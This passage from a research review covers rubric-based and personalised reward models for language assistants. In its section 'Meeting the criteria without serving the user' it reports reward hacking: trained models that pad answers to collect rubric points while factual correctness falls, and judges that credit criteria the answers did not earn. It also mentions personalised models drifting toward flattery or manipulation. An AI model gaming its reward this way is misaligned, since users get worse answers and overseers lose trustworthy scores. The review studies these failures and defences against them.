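Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Other language models wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer to each prompt as a stand-in for expert knowledge. The main medical test was HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, some of which reward seeking missing context. Compared with training on a judge's direct rating of each answer, training with rubrics produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

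A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |
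| Rubric that clinicians wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points on their own, and 12 together. So some of the advantage in the headline result comes from telling the judge what an expert would say, which doesn't require a rubric. Writing criteria for each prompt still seems to matter, because a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse. The exact weights seem to matter less. In another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

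GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the main results, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's grading tendencies. The overall score also can't show whether the assistants learned to ask for missing context, because the criteria also cover many other things.

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote checklists for 130,000 requests from real conversations. To write them, they had small models answer each request, with varying success, and then had a larger model list the ways an answer could fail. A judge scored each answer on each item 25 times, and the scores were averaged. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result also counted towards the score. The researchers used the weighted scores to choose the better of two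 answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these choices with direct preference optimisation.

The table compares this with two other ways of choosing the better answer: a leading reward model (Skywork) and the same judge without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
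| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved every score, though the gain on IFEval was negligible. Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, the two tests of general requests, so the paper's title overstates the result. Checklists helped most on requests with several explicit requirements. On FollowBench's "content" constraints, which narrow what an open question is asking for, the checklist raised the score from 60.0 to 66.4, while Skywork lowered it to 52.8. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models neglect parts of the prompt. But these benchmarks mostly test stated requirements, so they provide little evidence about context the user has left out.

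### Can a model write the criteria?

People cannot write rubrics for every training prompt, so language models write most of them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how good these model-written rubrics are. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, choosing many because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Seven LLM judges then chose the better answer under three conditions.

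| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics for the same request did not close the gap. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human lists, compared with 58.0% using its own full list.

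One request closely resembles the coffee question. A user writes, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for noticing that the rate is missing and asking for it. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejects an answer that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%. A developer who trained the assistant on the generated rubric would teach it to guess the rate.

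Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists directly. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a short human list can leave out sensible criteria. The difficult pairs probably make the accuracy gap larger than it would be on ordinary requests.

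These results seem to conflict with *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which an assistant trained with generated rubrics did about as well as one trained with clinicians' rubrics. The likely explanation is that the generated rubrics were written with a reference answer, since they did worse without one. Other work suggests that models need expert material to write good criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated rubrics for HealthBench prompts missed the detailed, clinically grounded criteria that people had written, and that showing the model rubrics for similar requests helped. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) used expert guidance to generate rubrics. On two of three benchmarks, its scores matched those from expert-written rubrics more closely than any other method's.

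Expert material doesn't supply facts about the user, though. If the reference answer to the coffee question describes only the benefits, a model that derives criteria from it will write a rubric that favours answer A. An expert who assumes a typical asker can pass on that assumption, just as an annotator can.

A judge also has to apply the criteria correctly. Even with human rubrics, the judges in *RubricBench* were wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Some noted that an answer broke an essential requirement but still chose it for its clearer explanation. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context to a rubric could bring model graders closer to human ones, but the effect depended on the subject and the grader. On one of its datasets, models agreed with people most where the people agreed with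 each other, so a rubric may help least on requests where annotators disagree.

### Meeting the criteria without serving the user

An assistant trained on a rubric may learn to collect points without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, 2026) measures two ways this can happen. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the results.

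The judge may give credit that an answer hasn't earned. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria at the first check and 65% by the end of training. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic. For example, an answer that says "some people should limit coffee" might get credit for warning about blood pressure.

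A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves things out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts without it. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

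Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the criteria. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, while 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The coffee rubric has the same weakness. An answer that describes the benefits, warns about blood pressure and asks about health conditions scores a perfect 1. It would still score 1 if it also discussed pregnancy, anxiety, sleep and a dozen medicines, although most askers would have to search for the part that applied to them.

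The judges without a rubric are not users either, and they may undervalue detail that a particular patient needs. Such detail could justify some of the lost conciseness, but not the drop in factual correctness. The researchers ran each training setup only once, and the correlation they found between the balance of criteria and the decline does not prove causation. The problem also extends to clinician-written rubrics such as HealthBench's, where about 76% of the weight rewards including something. On HealthBench prompts, judges without a rubric again preferred the original model's answers, even though the trained model's HealthBench score had risen. A higher HealthBench score, including the one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, is therefore weaker evidence of better medical answers than it appears.

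Developers can add criteria against padding. Viswanathan and colleagues found in early trials that their models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added a maximum-weight item to every checklist that required a direct response without unnecessary information and a tone suited to the context. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed adding penalties for specific faults but did not test this.

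Other researchers change the rubric or the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly selected criteria at every training step, so that the assistant doesn't train on a fixed list. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study the judge's part in the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they give a judge known biases and observe when the assistant starts to exploit them.

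Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge. The assistant writes answers after being shown the rubric, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the assistant learns to do unprompted what the rubric rewards. It followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, both stopped improving at about the same time, while the training reward continued to rise.

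### General principles

Developers also put context into words by writing one document of general principles for all requests, leaving the model to work out what they imply for each. Anthropic's version, *Claude’s Constitution*, describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith favour good judgement over strict rules in most cases, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. They accept that rules are more predictable and easier to check, and keep a few for the most dangerous requests. They also worry that a rigid rule could teach a model something unintended. For example, training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't help the person, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the user.

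The constitution distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and ties it to people's deeper interests and intentions. For the coffee question, this principle would favour an answer that considers why the person might be asking, but it doesn't specify whether the model should warn the person, ask a question or do neither.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec covers how a model should handle underspecified instructions, especially when it acts on the user's behalf and must fill in details without causing unwanted side effects. The October version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.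 OpenAI published a newer version in August 2026.

These passages describe how the companies want their models to behave, but don't show that the models do. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and say Anthropic will report differences in places such as its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Testing whether models follow the principles would require giving them the same request in several contexts, much as reversal pairs do for reward models.

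Existing experiments provide only indirect evidence. Askell and Carlsmith hope that Claude will usually understand a situation well enough to construct any rule Anthropic might have written for it. Constructing such a rule resembles writing a rubric from a request, which the seven judges in *RubricBench* did poorly. However, none of those judges was a Claude model, and writing criteria may be harder than giving a good answer. In *ContextAdapt*, models nearly always recommended appropriate professional conduct but often cited the wrong rule, so a model may act well even when it can't state the standard that applies.

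### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the criteria in rubrics and constitutions should describe the norms of a good assistant rather than people's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, and often revise those preferences as circumstances change. A preference is therefore evidence about what someone values, but it may not carry over to another situation. A single score can work for a narrow task like buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For an assistant that helps with everything over a long period, it isn't clear which of a person's changing preferences the score should represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the context-conditioned reward models of Pitis and colleagues a reasonable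 intermediate step, but one that only combines solutions to separate narrow problems.

They add that annotators rarely report their own preferences. An annotator who judges how well an answer follows instructions is making what the paper calls a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement, assessing the answer as an example of assistance. On this view, preference-based alignment already teaches norms for a role, and developers have misdescribed it. In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants or extend a preference from one context to another without good reason. It respects the person's right to make hard choices and considers other people's interests.

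The coffee question shows why the distinction could matter. Annotators who choose for themselves split 70–30 between A and B. If they judge what a good assistant should tell a stranger, many in both groups might favour giving the benefits and asking about health conditions. The disagreement would shrink without anyone's preferences changing. This prediction is plausible, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did not test it, and they present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive case.

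Somebody must choose the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to negotiate standards for each role it plays. Where people cannot agree, they suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own system if this does little harm to others. They also expect agreement on principles to be easier than agreement on how to weigh everyone's preferences. That may be true of "respect the user's autonomy", but people who accept this principle can still disagree about whether an unrequested health warning violates it. Someone also has to decide what people would hypothetically accept, and in practice that is probably the developer.

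Current practice is some way from negotiation. Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution, with contributions from colleagues and several Claude models. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that if Anthropic thinks the text is inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version for ordinary readers. People can hardly negotiate standards they find hard to read. The chosen norms will also need revision. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers it far too early to make the document difficult to amend. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods fix their signal when developers collect the data, so a model can keep following a norm after society has changed it.

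During training, an LLM judge often has to interpret the norms. When asked whether "a good assistant" would write a given answer, it may fall back on what it learned in its own training, as judges did when given new definitions of "unsafe". Its idea of a good assistant probably comes in part from comparisons in which annotators had to guess who was asking, so the preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace could still determine how the judge applies the norm.

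## Learning one user's preferences and when they apply

People who agree on how a good assistant should behave can still want different answers from it. If two people with hypertension ask about coffee, one may want a one-sentence warning and the other a full explanation. A personalised reward model adapts its scores to one user, usually using a few of that user's past choices. Users don't have to describe themselves, but the model has to infer what their choices have in common and whether that is relevant to the next request.

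### Ways to represent a user

The simplest design adds a stored description of the user, like the profiles Pitis and colleagues tested, to the reward model's input. The user can read and correct the description, but a reward model may not respond to it properly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used prompts to steer reward models towards the preferences of particular groups on controversial topics. The models matched several demographic groups poorly, and prompting alone did not fix this.

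A developer can instead put the user's past choices in the model's input, with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer for each. The model's parameters stay the same, so it can serve a new user immediately. However, it has to infer the user's preference again for every answer it scores, and a long history slows it down.

A third design compresses the history into a user vector, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as input along with the prompt and answer. In some versions, all users share a few scoring functions, and the vector sets how much each function counts for this user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses when such methods can find the best answer for each user. These methods need training data from people who differ in the ways that matter for those answers. For example, if nobody in the data cared about health risks, the model would probably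 not learn a scoring function for them.

Developers can also change some of the reward model's parameters for each user. At the extreme, every user gets a separate reward model. A method that needs less compute briefly updates the model on a few of the user's choices just before scoring. Either way, a model that adapts to very little data may learn coincidental patterns instead of the user's preferences.

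### An early user vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trained two networks together. The first, called the encoder, reads several of one person's choices, $C$, and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over user vectors $z$. The second is a reward model that returns $r(x,y,z)$. Training maximises

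$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favours vectors that help predict the person's other choices. The second keeps the distribution of vectors close to a fixed starting distribution $p(z)$, so that it moves away only when the person's choices support the change. The spread of the distribution measures the model's uncertainty about the user. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues used this spread to pick the most informative questions, and needed half as many.

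Their main language test, UF-P-2, has two simulated users. One always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, and the test keeps only pairs of answers on which they disagree. A shared reward model gives both users the same ranking, so it can be right only about half the time. With the small language model GPT-2, the shared model scored 49.84%, while the user vector raised accuracy to 74.75%. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional model scored 49.57%, because it can represent the disagreement but has no information about which user is asking. With four simulated users, the gap was smaller, with 61.49% for the user vector and 53.48% for the shared model.

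*Using Context Is Not Enough* later tested the user vector on its own version of UF-P-2 and did not reproduce the gain. It reports 50.16% and 50.24% for two newer small models. This was not an exact replication, since the underlying models and data preparation differed, but the fall from 75% to chance after such changes shows that the method is fragile.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests why the reward model learns to ignore a user's vector. The encoder has to compress complicated, noisy choices, so its vectors are unreliable early in training. Meanwhile, the reward model can reduce its loss using just the prompt and the answers. Researchers can detect this problem by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a user's history, which simulates someone with the opposite tastes. If the encoder returns nearly the same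 distribution, the vector contains no information about the user. The paper builds a new training method around this swap, but in the later comparison that method also stayed near chance on UF-P-2, at 52.68% and 50.60%.

### How the designs compare

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, using Llama-2-7B for most of them. A separate reward model for each user was hard to beat. The only method that did consistently better, by up to 6%, learned a vector for each user and minimised

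$$-\alpha \log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, u) - (1-\alpha) \log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, u_0)$$

Here $u$ is the user's own vector, $u_0$ is a generic vector shared by all users, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The generic vector lets the model learn what most people like from everyone's choices. The weakest method retrieved the user's three most relevant past choices and added them to the input. Its accuracy was close to chance, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of a model of this size.

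Personalisation helped only where users disagreed. In one dataset, five real annotators judged Reddit summaries, and a majority vote matched each of them 81–87% of the time. All the methods except retrieval performed about equally on this dataset. Among simulated users who strongly disagreed with each other, the gap between methods reached 36%.

Average accuracy also hid which users benefited. One simulated user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. For this user, the shared reward model worked badly, a separate model worked well, and the method with the best average accuracy was only partly successful. A developer who picks a method by its average accuracy may fail the people who most need personalisation.

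New users also can't supply nearly enough choices to train a separate model for each of them. Group preference optimisation trains across many users so that it can learn from few examples. Dong and colleagues found that, with only 30 to 300 choices, it approached the accuracy of separate models trained on 100,000. But even 30 comparisons are a lot to ask of someone with a simple question about coffee.

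Dong and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a reward model trained for safety and reasoning to individual simulated users lowered its accuracy on tests of those abilities by up to 20%. Fine-tuning on the Reddit summaries, where there was little to personalise, barely changed that accuracy. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so the accuracy gains from personalisation may be smaller with real people.

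*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark of 2,830 questions, each with the asker's earlier questions and a list of what this person wants from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet these criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters scored how well the answers met the criteria, and the two kinds averaged about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5. Gemini-3-Flash was also the best of the reward models and LLM judges tested, choosing the answer written to meet the criteria 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject.

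The main test withheld the user's history, so that figure doesn't measure how well the models use information about a person. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models scored above 50% because personal criteria partly overlap with what most people want. The raters also scored the rejected answers lower for general helpfulness (4.3–4.6, against 4.9–5.0), so a judge could sometimes choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

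Adding the raw history made the reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into written criteria for the current question. With these criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its level without any history, and it was nearly perfect when the reward models were given the true criteria. The hard step is therefore inferring what someone wants now from what they asked before. This fits Pitis and colleagues' finding that reward models handle a stated criterion better than a scenario from which they must infer one.

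### Reversing a user's choices

The reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* received four of a user's past choices in their input. On UF-P-2, these examples raised the training accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, from 48.44% to 97.06%, but the model scored only 53.33% on new comparisons. It had evidently used the examples to fit the training data without learning the user's preferences.

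The researchers then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples to represent a user with the opposite tastes, without changing the text. They kept only swaps that should also reverse the preference on the new pair under the rules defining the simulated users. On average, only 14.05% of the models' previously correct predictions flipped.

This partly repeats the low-accuracy result, since a model that ignored the labels would score about 50% on UF-P-2 and never flip. The reversal test also distinguishes between what the model learns from the examples' text and what it learns from their labels. Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. With that instruction, the flip rate of Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 6.83% to 8.98% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.82% to 8.17% on the version with four users.

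The proposed remedy, preference-aligned test-time training, writes the choices into the model's parameters. Let $k(x,y)$ be an internal activation of the model at the end of an answer. For each past choice, the method adjusts a weight matrix $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,\big(k_w - k_l\big)^{\top}$$

Here $k_w$ and $k_l$ are the activations for the chosen and rejected answers, $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $v$ is a direction derived from the layer that computes the score. In a simplified version with one layer, the update changes the score of a new answer by

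$$\Delta r(x,y) = c \sum_i \big(k_{w,i} - k_{l,i}\big) \cdot k(x,y)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. An answer gains if it resembles the answers the user chose more than those they rejected. Swapping every label reverses the sign of every term, so the adjustment reverses exactly. The updated matrix serves only this user, and the model no longer needs the examples in its input.

The average flip rate rose to 77.81%. The table gives Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on new comparisons. PersonalLLM, in the last column, simulates users by mixing the scores of ten reward models in different proportions.

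| How the model represents the user | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (shared reward model) | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Written summary of past choices | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Poddar and colleagues' user vector | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned weights on shared scoring functions | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
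| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Across the three datasets and two base models, test-time training beat the strongest competing method by 3.94 points on average and by up to 5.85. It also took a little over half as long as including the examples in every input, because the model scores new answers without them.

The highest score was on UF-P-2, the easiest test. It uses the same two simulated users in training and testing, so the model only has to recognise which of them it is serving. Accuracy was only about 61% on PersonalLLM, which has 120 test users, 20 of them new. The experiments used models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at reading the labels.

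The simulated users in all three datasets also apply one rule to every request, but real people don't. Someone who usually chooses cautious answers about their own health may not want any caution in a paragraph for school on the benefits of coffee. A model could pass the reversal test perfectly and still misjudge when a user's preference applies.

### Finding the preference that fits the request

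*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell which of a user's preferences applies to the current request. In one example, a researcher asking for help with a paper wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, because of an earlier disagreement, but to embrace computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The researcher never states these preferences outright, but gradually reveals them by complaining about the assistant's drafts.

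The benchmark has 756 such histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. The model being tested must predict what the user will want this time. GPT-4o splits the true preference and the model's guess into separate requirements and matches the two sets. Precision is the share of the guessed requirements that the user has, and recall is the share of the user's requirements that the guess covers.

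None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% and 64.6%. When Kim and colleagues gave the models only the relevant earlier conversations, a combined measure of precision and recall rose by about 20 to 30 points for most of them, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right part of the history. DeepSeek-R1 had applied a preference from the wrong context in 86% of a sample of its worst errors. Llama-3.1-405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the request alone.

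Models handled users whose preferences had changed over time better than users with opposite preferences in different contexts. Recency seems to explain this, because models did better whenever the relevant conversations came last, as they usually do after a change of mind. A model that follows the most recent preference will do well with these users without understanding why their preferences changed. But if the researcher had worked with Dr. Park yesterday and returned to Dr. Chen today, the model would write the wrong draft.

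Summarising each earlier conversation helped weak models but not strong ones. It mostly raised recall, so the summaries made preferences easier to extract but didn't show which were relevant. When Kim and colleagues told the models the true preference, answers from seven of the ten models averaged above 9 out of 10 for satisfying it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated most of the data, including the conversations. The preferences are deliberately too unusual to guess from common sense, so ordinary users may be more predictable. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

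### Setting a known preference aside

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave much newer models the relevant preference directly and tested whether they followed it when they shouldn't. An assistant makes this mistake when it warns a user with hypertension about coffee, though the user is asking on behalf of a healthy friend.

PairPref has 1,227 pairs of situations, built around 45 preferences. Within a pair, the stored preference and the request stay the same. For example, a user who thinks only mouth-numbingly spicy food is worth ordering asks, "What should I order?" In one situation the user is eating alone, and in the other they are sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user still has the preference in the second situation, but it should not determine the recommendation.

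In the selection task, models choose from the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges doing so, one departs from it without comment, and one answers a different request. A model succeeds on a pair if it follows the preference in the first situation and chooses either reply that departs from it in the second. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. In the writing task, models write their own answers and an LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assesses them. A model succeeds if its first answer uses the preference, its second does not use it at all, and both suit their situations.

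| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Wrote suitable answers to both | Used the preference in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
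| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Most models recognised the right reply more often than not, but rarely wrote suitable answers for both situations. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the first two columns directly, because the scoring differs and a written answer fails if it relies on the preference even implicitly. The last column, which is easier to interpret, shows that all eight models usually followed the preference in both situations, and did so almost as often on pairs where they had chosen the right replies.

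One of the invented users refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand, and wants advice on what to get at a market hall. If the user's prepaid wristband has plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 chooses the pour-over, and if the credit covers only the self-serve urn, it chooses the house drip coffee. But when it writes its own answer to the second situation, it begins "Skip the urn", suggests spending the credit on food, and proposes walking to a café that makes pour-over coffee. The judge marked this answer as failing to fit the situation.

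That verdict is debatable. According to the stored preference, the user *only* drinks hand-poured coffee, and a friend who knew this might well give the same advice. Some of the failures in the writing task may therefore be reasonable disagreements about how firm a preference is. The noodle case is a clearer failure, because following the preference would spoil another person's meal.

Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying to the current task. In the selection task, Claude Opus 5 then wrongly followed the preference in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%, but it also followed the preference less often when it should have (67.6%, down from 76.4%). Of the five models that completed the writing task with this prompt, GPT-6 Astra improved the most, with suitable answers to both situations rising from 17.9% to 26.8%. GLM-5.3 and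 Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by a few points, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse.

Retrieving memories more selectively would not solve the problem, because the preference is on topic in both situations. A classifier given only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in 99.4% of cases. Another classifier was also given the situation and had to assess separately whether the preference was relevant and whether it applied. It recommended using the preference in 87.9% of situations where it applied and 25.2% where it did not. That gap of about 63 points is nearly as large as the best model's gap in the selection task. An assistant might do better if it made this decision before writing, and Lu and colleagues propose testing that.

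The exact figures warrant caution. GPT-5.5 invented the situations and replies, and another model checked them. Two people reviewed 200 pairs, but only after the researchers had revised situations in 107 of them. Both reviewers confirmed the original labels for all 93 unchanged pairs and for 180 of the 200 overall. They agreed less about the replies. Both accepted the reply that followed the preference in only 78.5% of the situations where the preference was meant to apply, so even a careful person might score well below 100% on the selection task.

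Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on the written answers. Lu and colleagues also excluded pairs in which either answer hedged, for example by recommending one dish if the user was alone and another if they had company. Excluding these pairs and invalid outputs removed between 6% and 18% of each model's pairs. Excluding hedged answers makes sense here because the situation is stated, but real requests often leave it out, and covering both possibilities may then be the best answer.

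PairPref tests assistants, but a personalised reward model also needs to judge when a preference applies. If it gives a higher score to every answer that follows a stored preference, training will push the assistant towards the errors in the last column of the table. Training the reward model on reversal pairs like these could help prevent that.

### Should assistants learn individual preferences?

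Some researchers think developers should aim for personal preferences despite these difficulties. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a single reward serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the assistant will learn to be direct. A person in the minority on formality, detail and style gets answers that suit them poorly in all three respects. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) cites a result that standard training combines people's preferences by Borda count. Gârbacea argues that no way of combining them is neutral between people's values.

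Gârbacea also claims that personalisation can help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. The claim may hold for tone or length, but it is less certain for a whole reward model, since Dong and colleagues found losses in safety and reasoning when they fitted models to individual users.

Gârbacea argues that some of a person's preferences are stable, such as communication style, while others properly depend on context. To the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from, Gârbacea therefore replies that we need better models rather than less personalisation. This is sound in principle, but models would have to tell the two kinds of preference apart, and those in CUPID mostly couldn't. Some PRISM participants also gave very different scores to identical exchanges, and a model fitted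 to each person would learn that noise too.

Critics also worry about losing shared standards, because an assistant that behaves differently for every user is harder to audit and its developer is harder to hold responsible. Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", in which tone, length, format and level of expertise could adapt freely. Sensitive topics and vulnerable users would need safeguards, such as telling users what the system has learned and letting them contest it. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information would stay the same for everyone.

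The coffee question only partly fits these bounds. The blood pressure warning is safety information, but it matters mainly to people with hypertension. Giving it to everyone would bother most users, while leaving it out for everyone would endanger those who need it. A better rule would let facts about a user change which risks the assistant mentions, but would not let the user's tastes remove a warning they need. A reward model that learns only from choices cannot apply this rule, because choices reflect both facts and tastes without separating them.

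Personalisation can also turn into flattery this way. Suppose a user with hypertension has always chosen cheerful answers over cautious ones. A personalised reward model that predicts this user perfectly will score answer A higher, even though the warning would do them more good. A shared reward model can make the same mistake, but other people's choices may raise its score for the warning. Gârbacea describes similar dangers over longer periods. An assistant that always confirms what users believe may trap them in a filter bubble, and one that satisfies their current values too well may remove the friction that leads people to reconsider.

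A detailed profile could also help a system manipulate its user, because it reveals which arguments and emotional appeals work on that person. Gârbacea accepts this risk but argues that a single standard also manipulates people, by homogenising them. The paper cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Homogenisation is a real problem, but calling it manipulation obscures how it differs from the risk of personalisation. A personalised model could exploit a particular person's weaknesses in a conversation that nobody else sees, while a shared model may nudge everyone towards the same bland view.

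A system can infer facts that a user never disclosed, which makes privacy harder to protect. Gârbacea notes that apparently harmless preferences about style and content can reveal health conditions, political views or sexual orientation. For example, someone who keeps choosing answers about low-salt recipes may unintentionally reveal something about their blood pressure. Gârbacea wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and favours preference models that people can inspect.

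The design affects whether users can have this control. They can read a written profile and correct its mistakes, but they can't do this with a vector or an updated weight matrix. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, written summaries scored close to the shared reward model, while the two methods that adapted parameters were the most accurate on PersonalLLM. The written criteria of Ma and colleagues are more promising because they are readable and often improved accuracy, but the model that produced them needed thousands of training examples with known user criteria.

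## Training the assistant on the score and checking it in use

A reward model that misjudges context harms users only when a developer uses its scores to select answers or train the assistant. Suppose an assistant answers "Is coffee good for you?" with A (the general benefits) half the time and B (the blood pressure warning) the other half. The reward model has no information about who is asking and always scores A higher. The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the user gets the highest-scoring one. With eight samples, the user gets B only if all eight are B, so the chance of getting B falls from 50% to about 0.4% (1 in 256).

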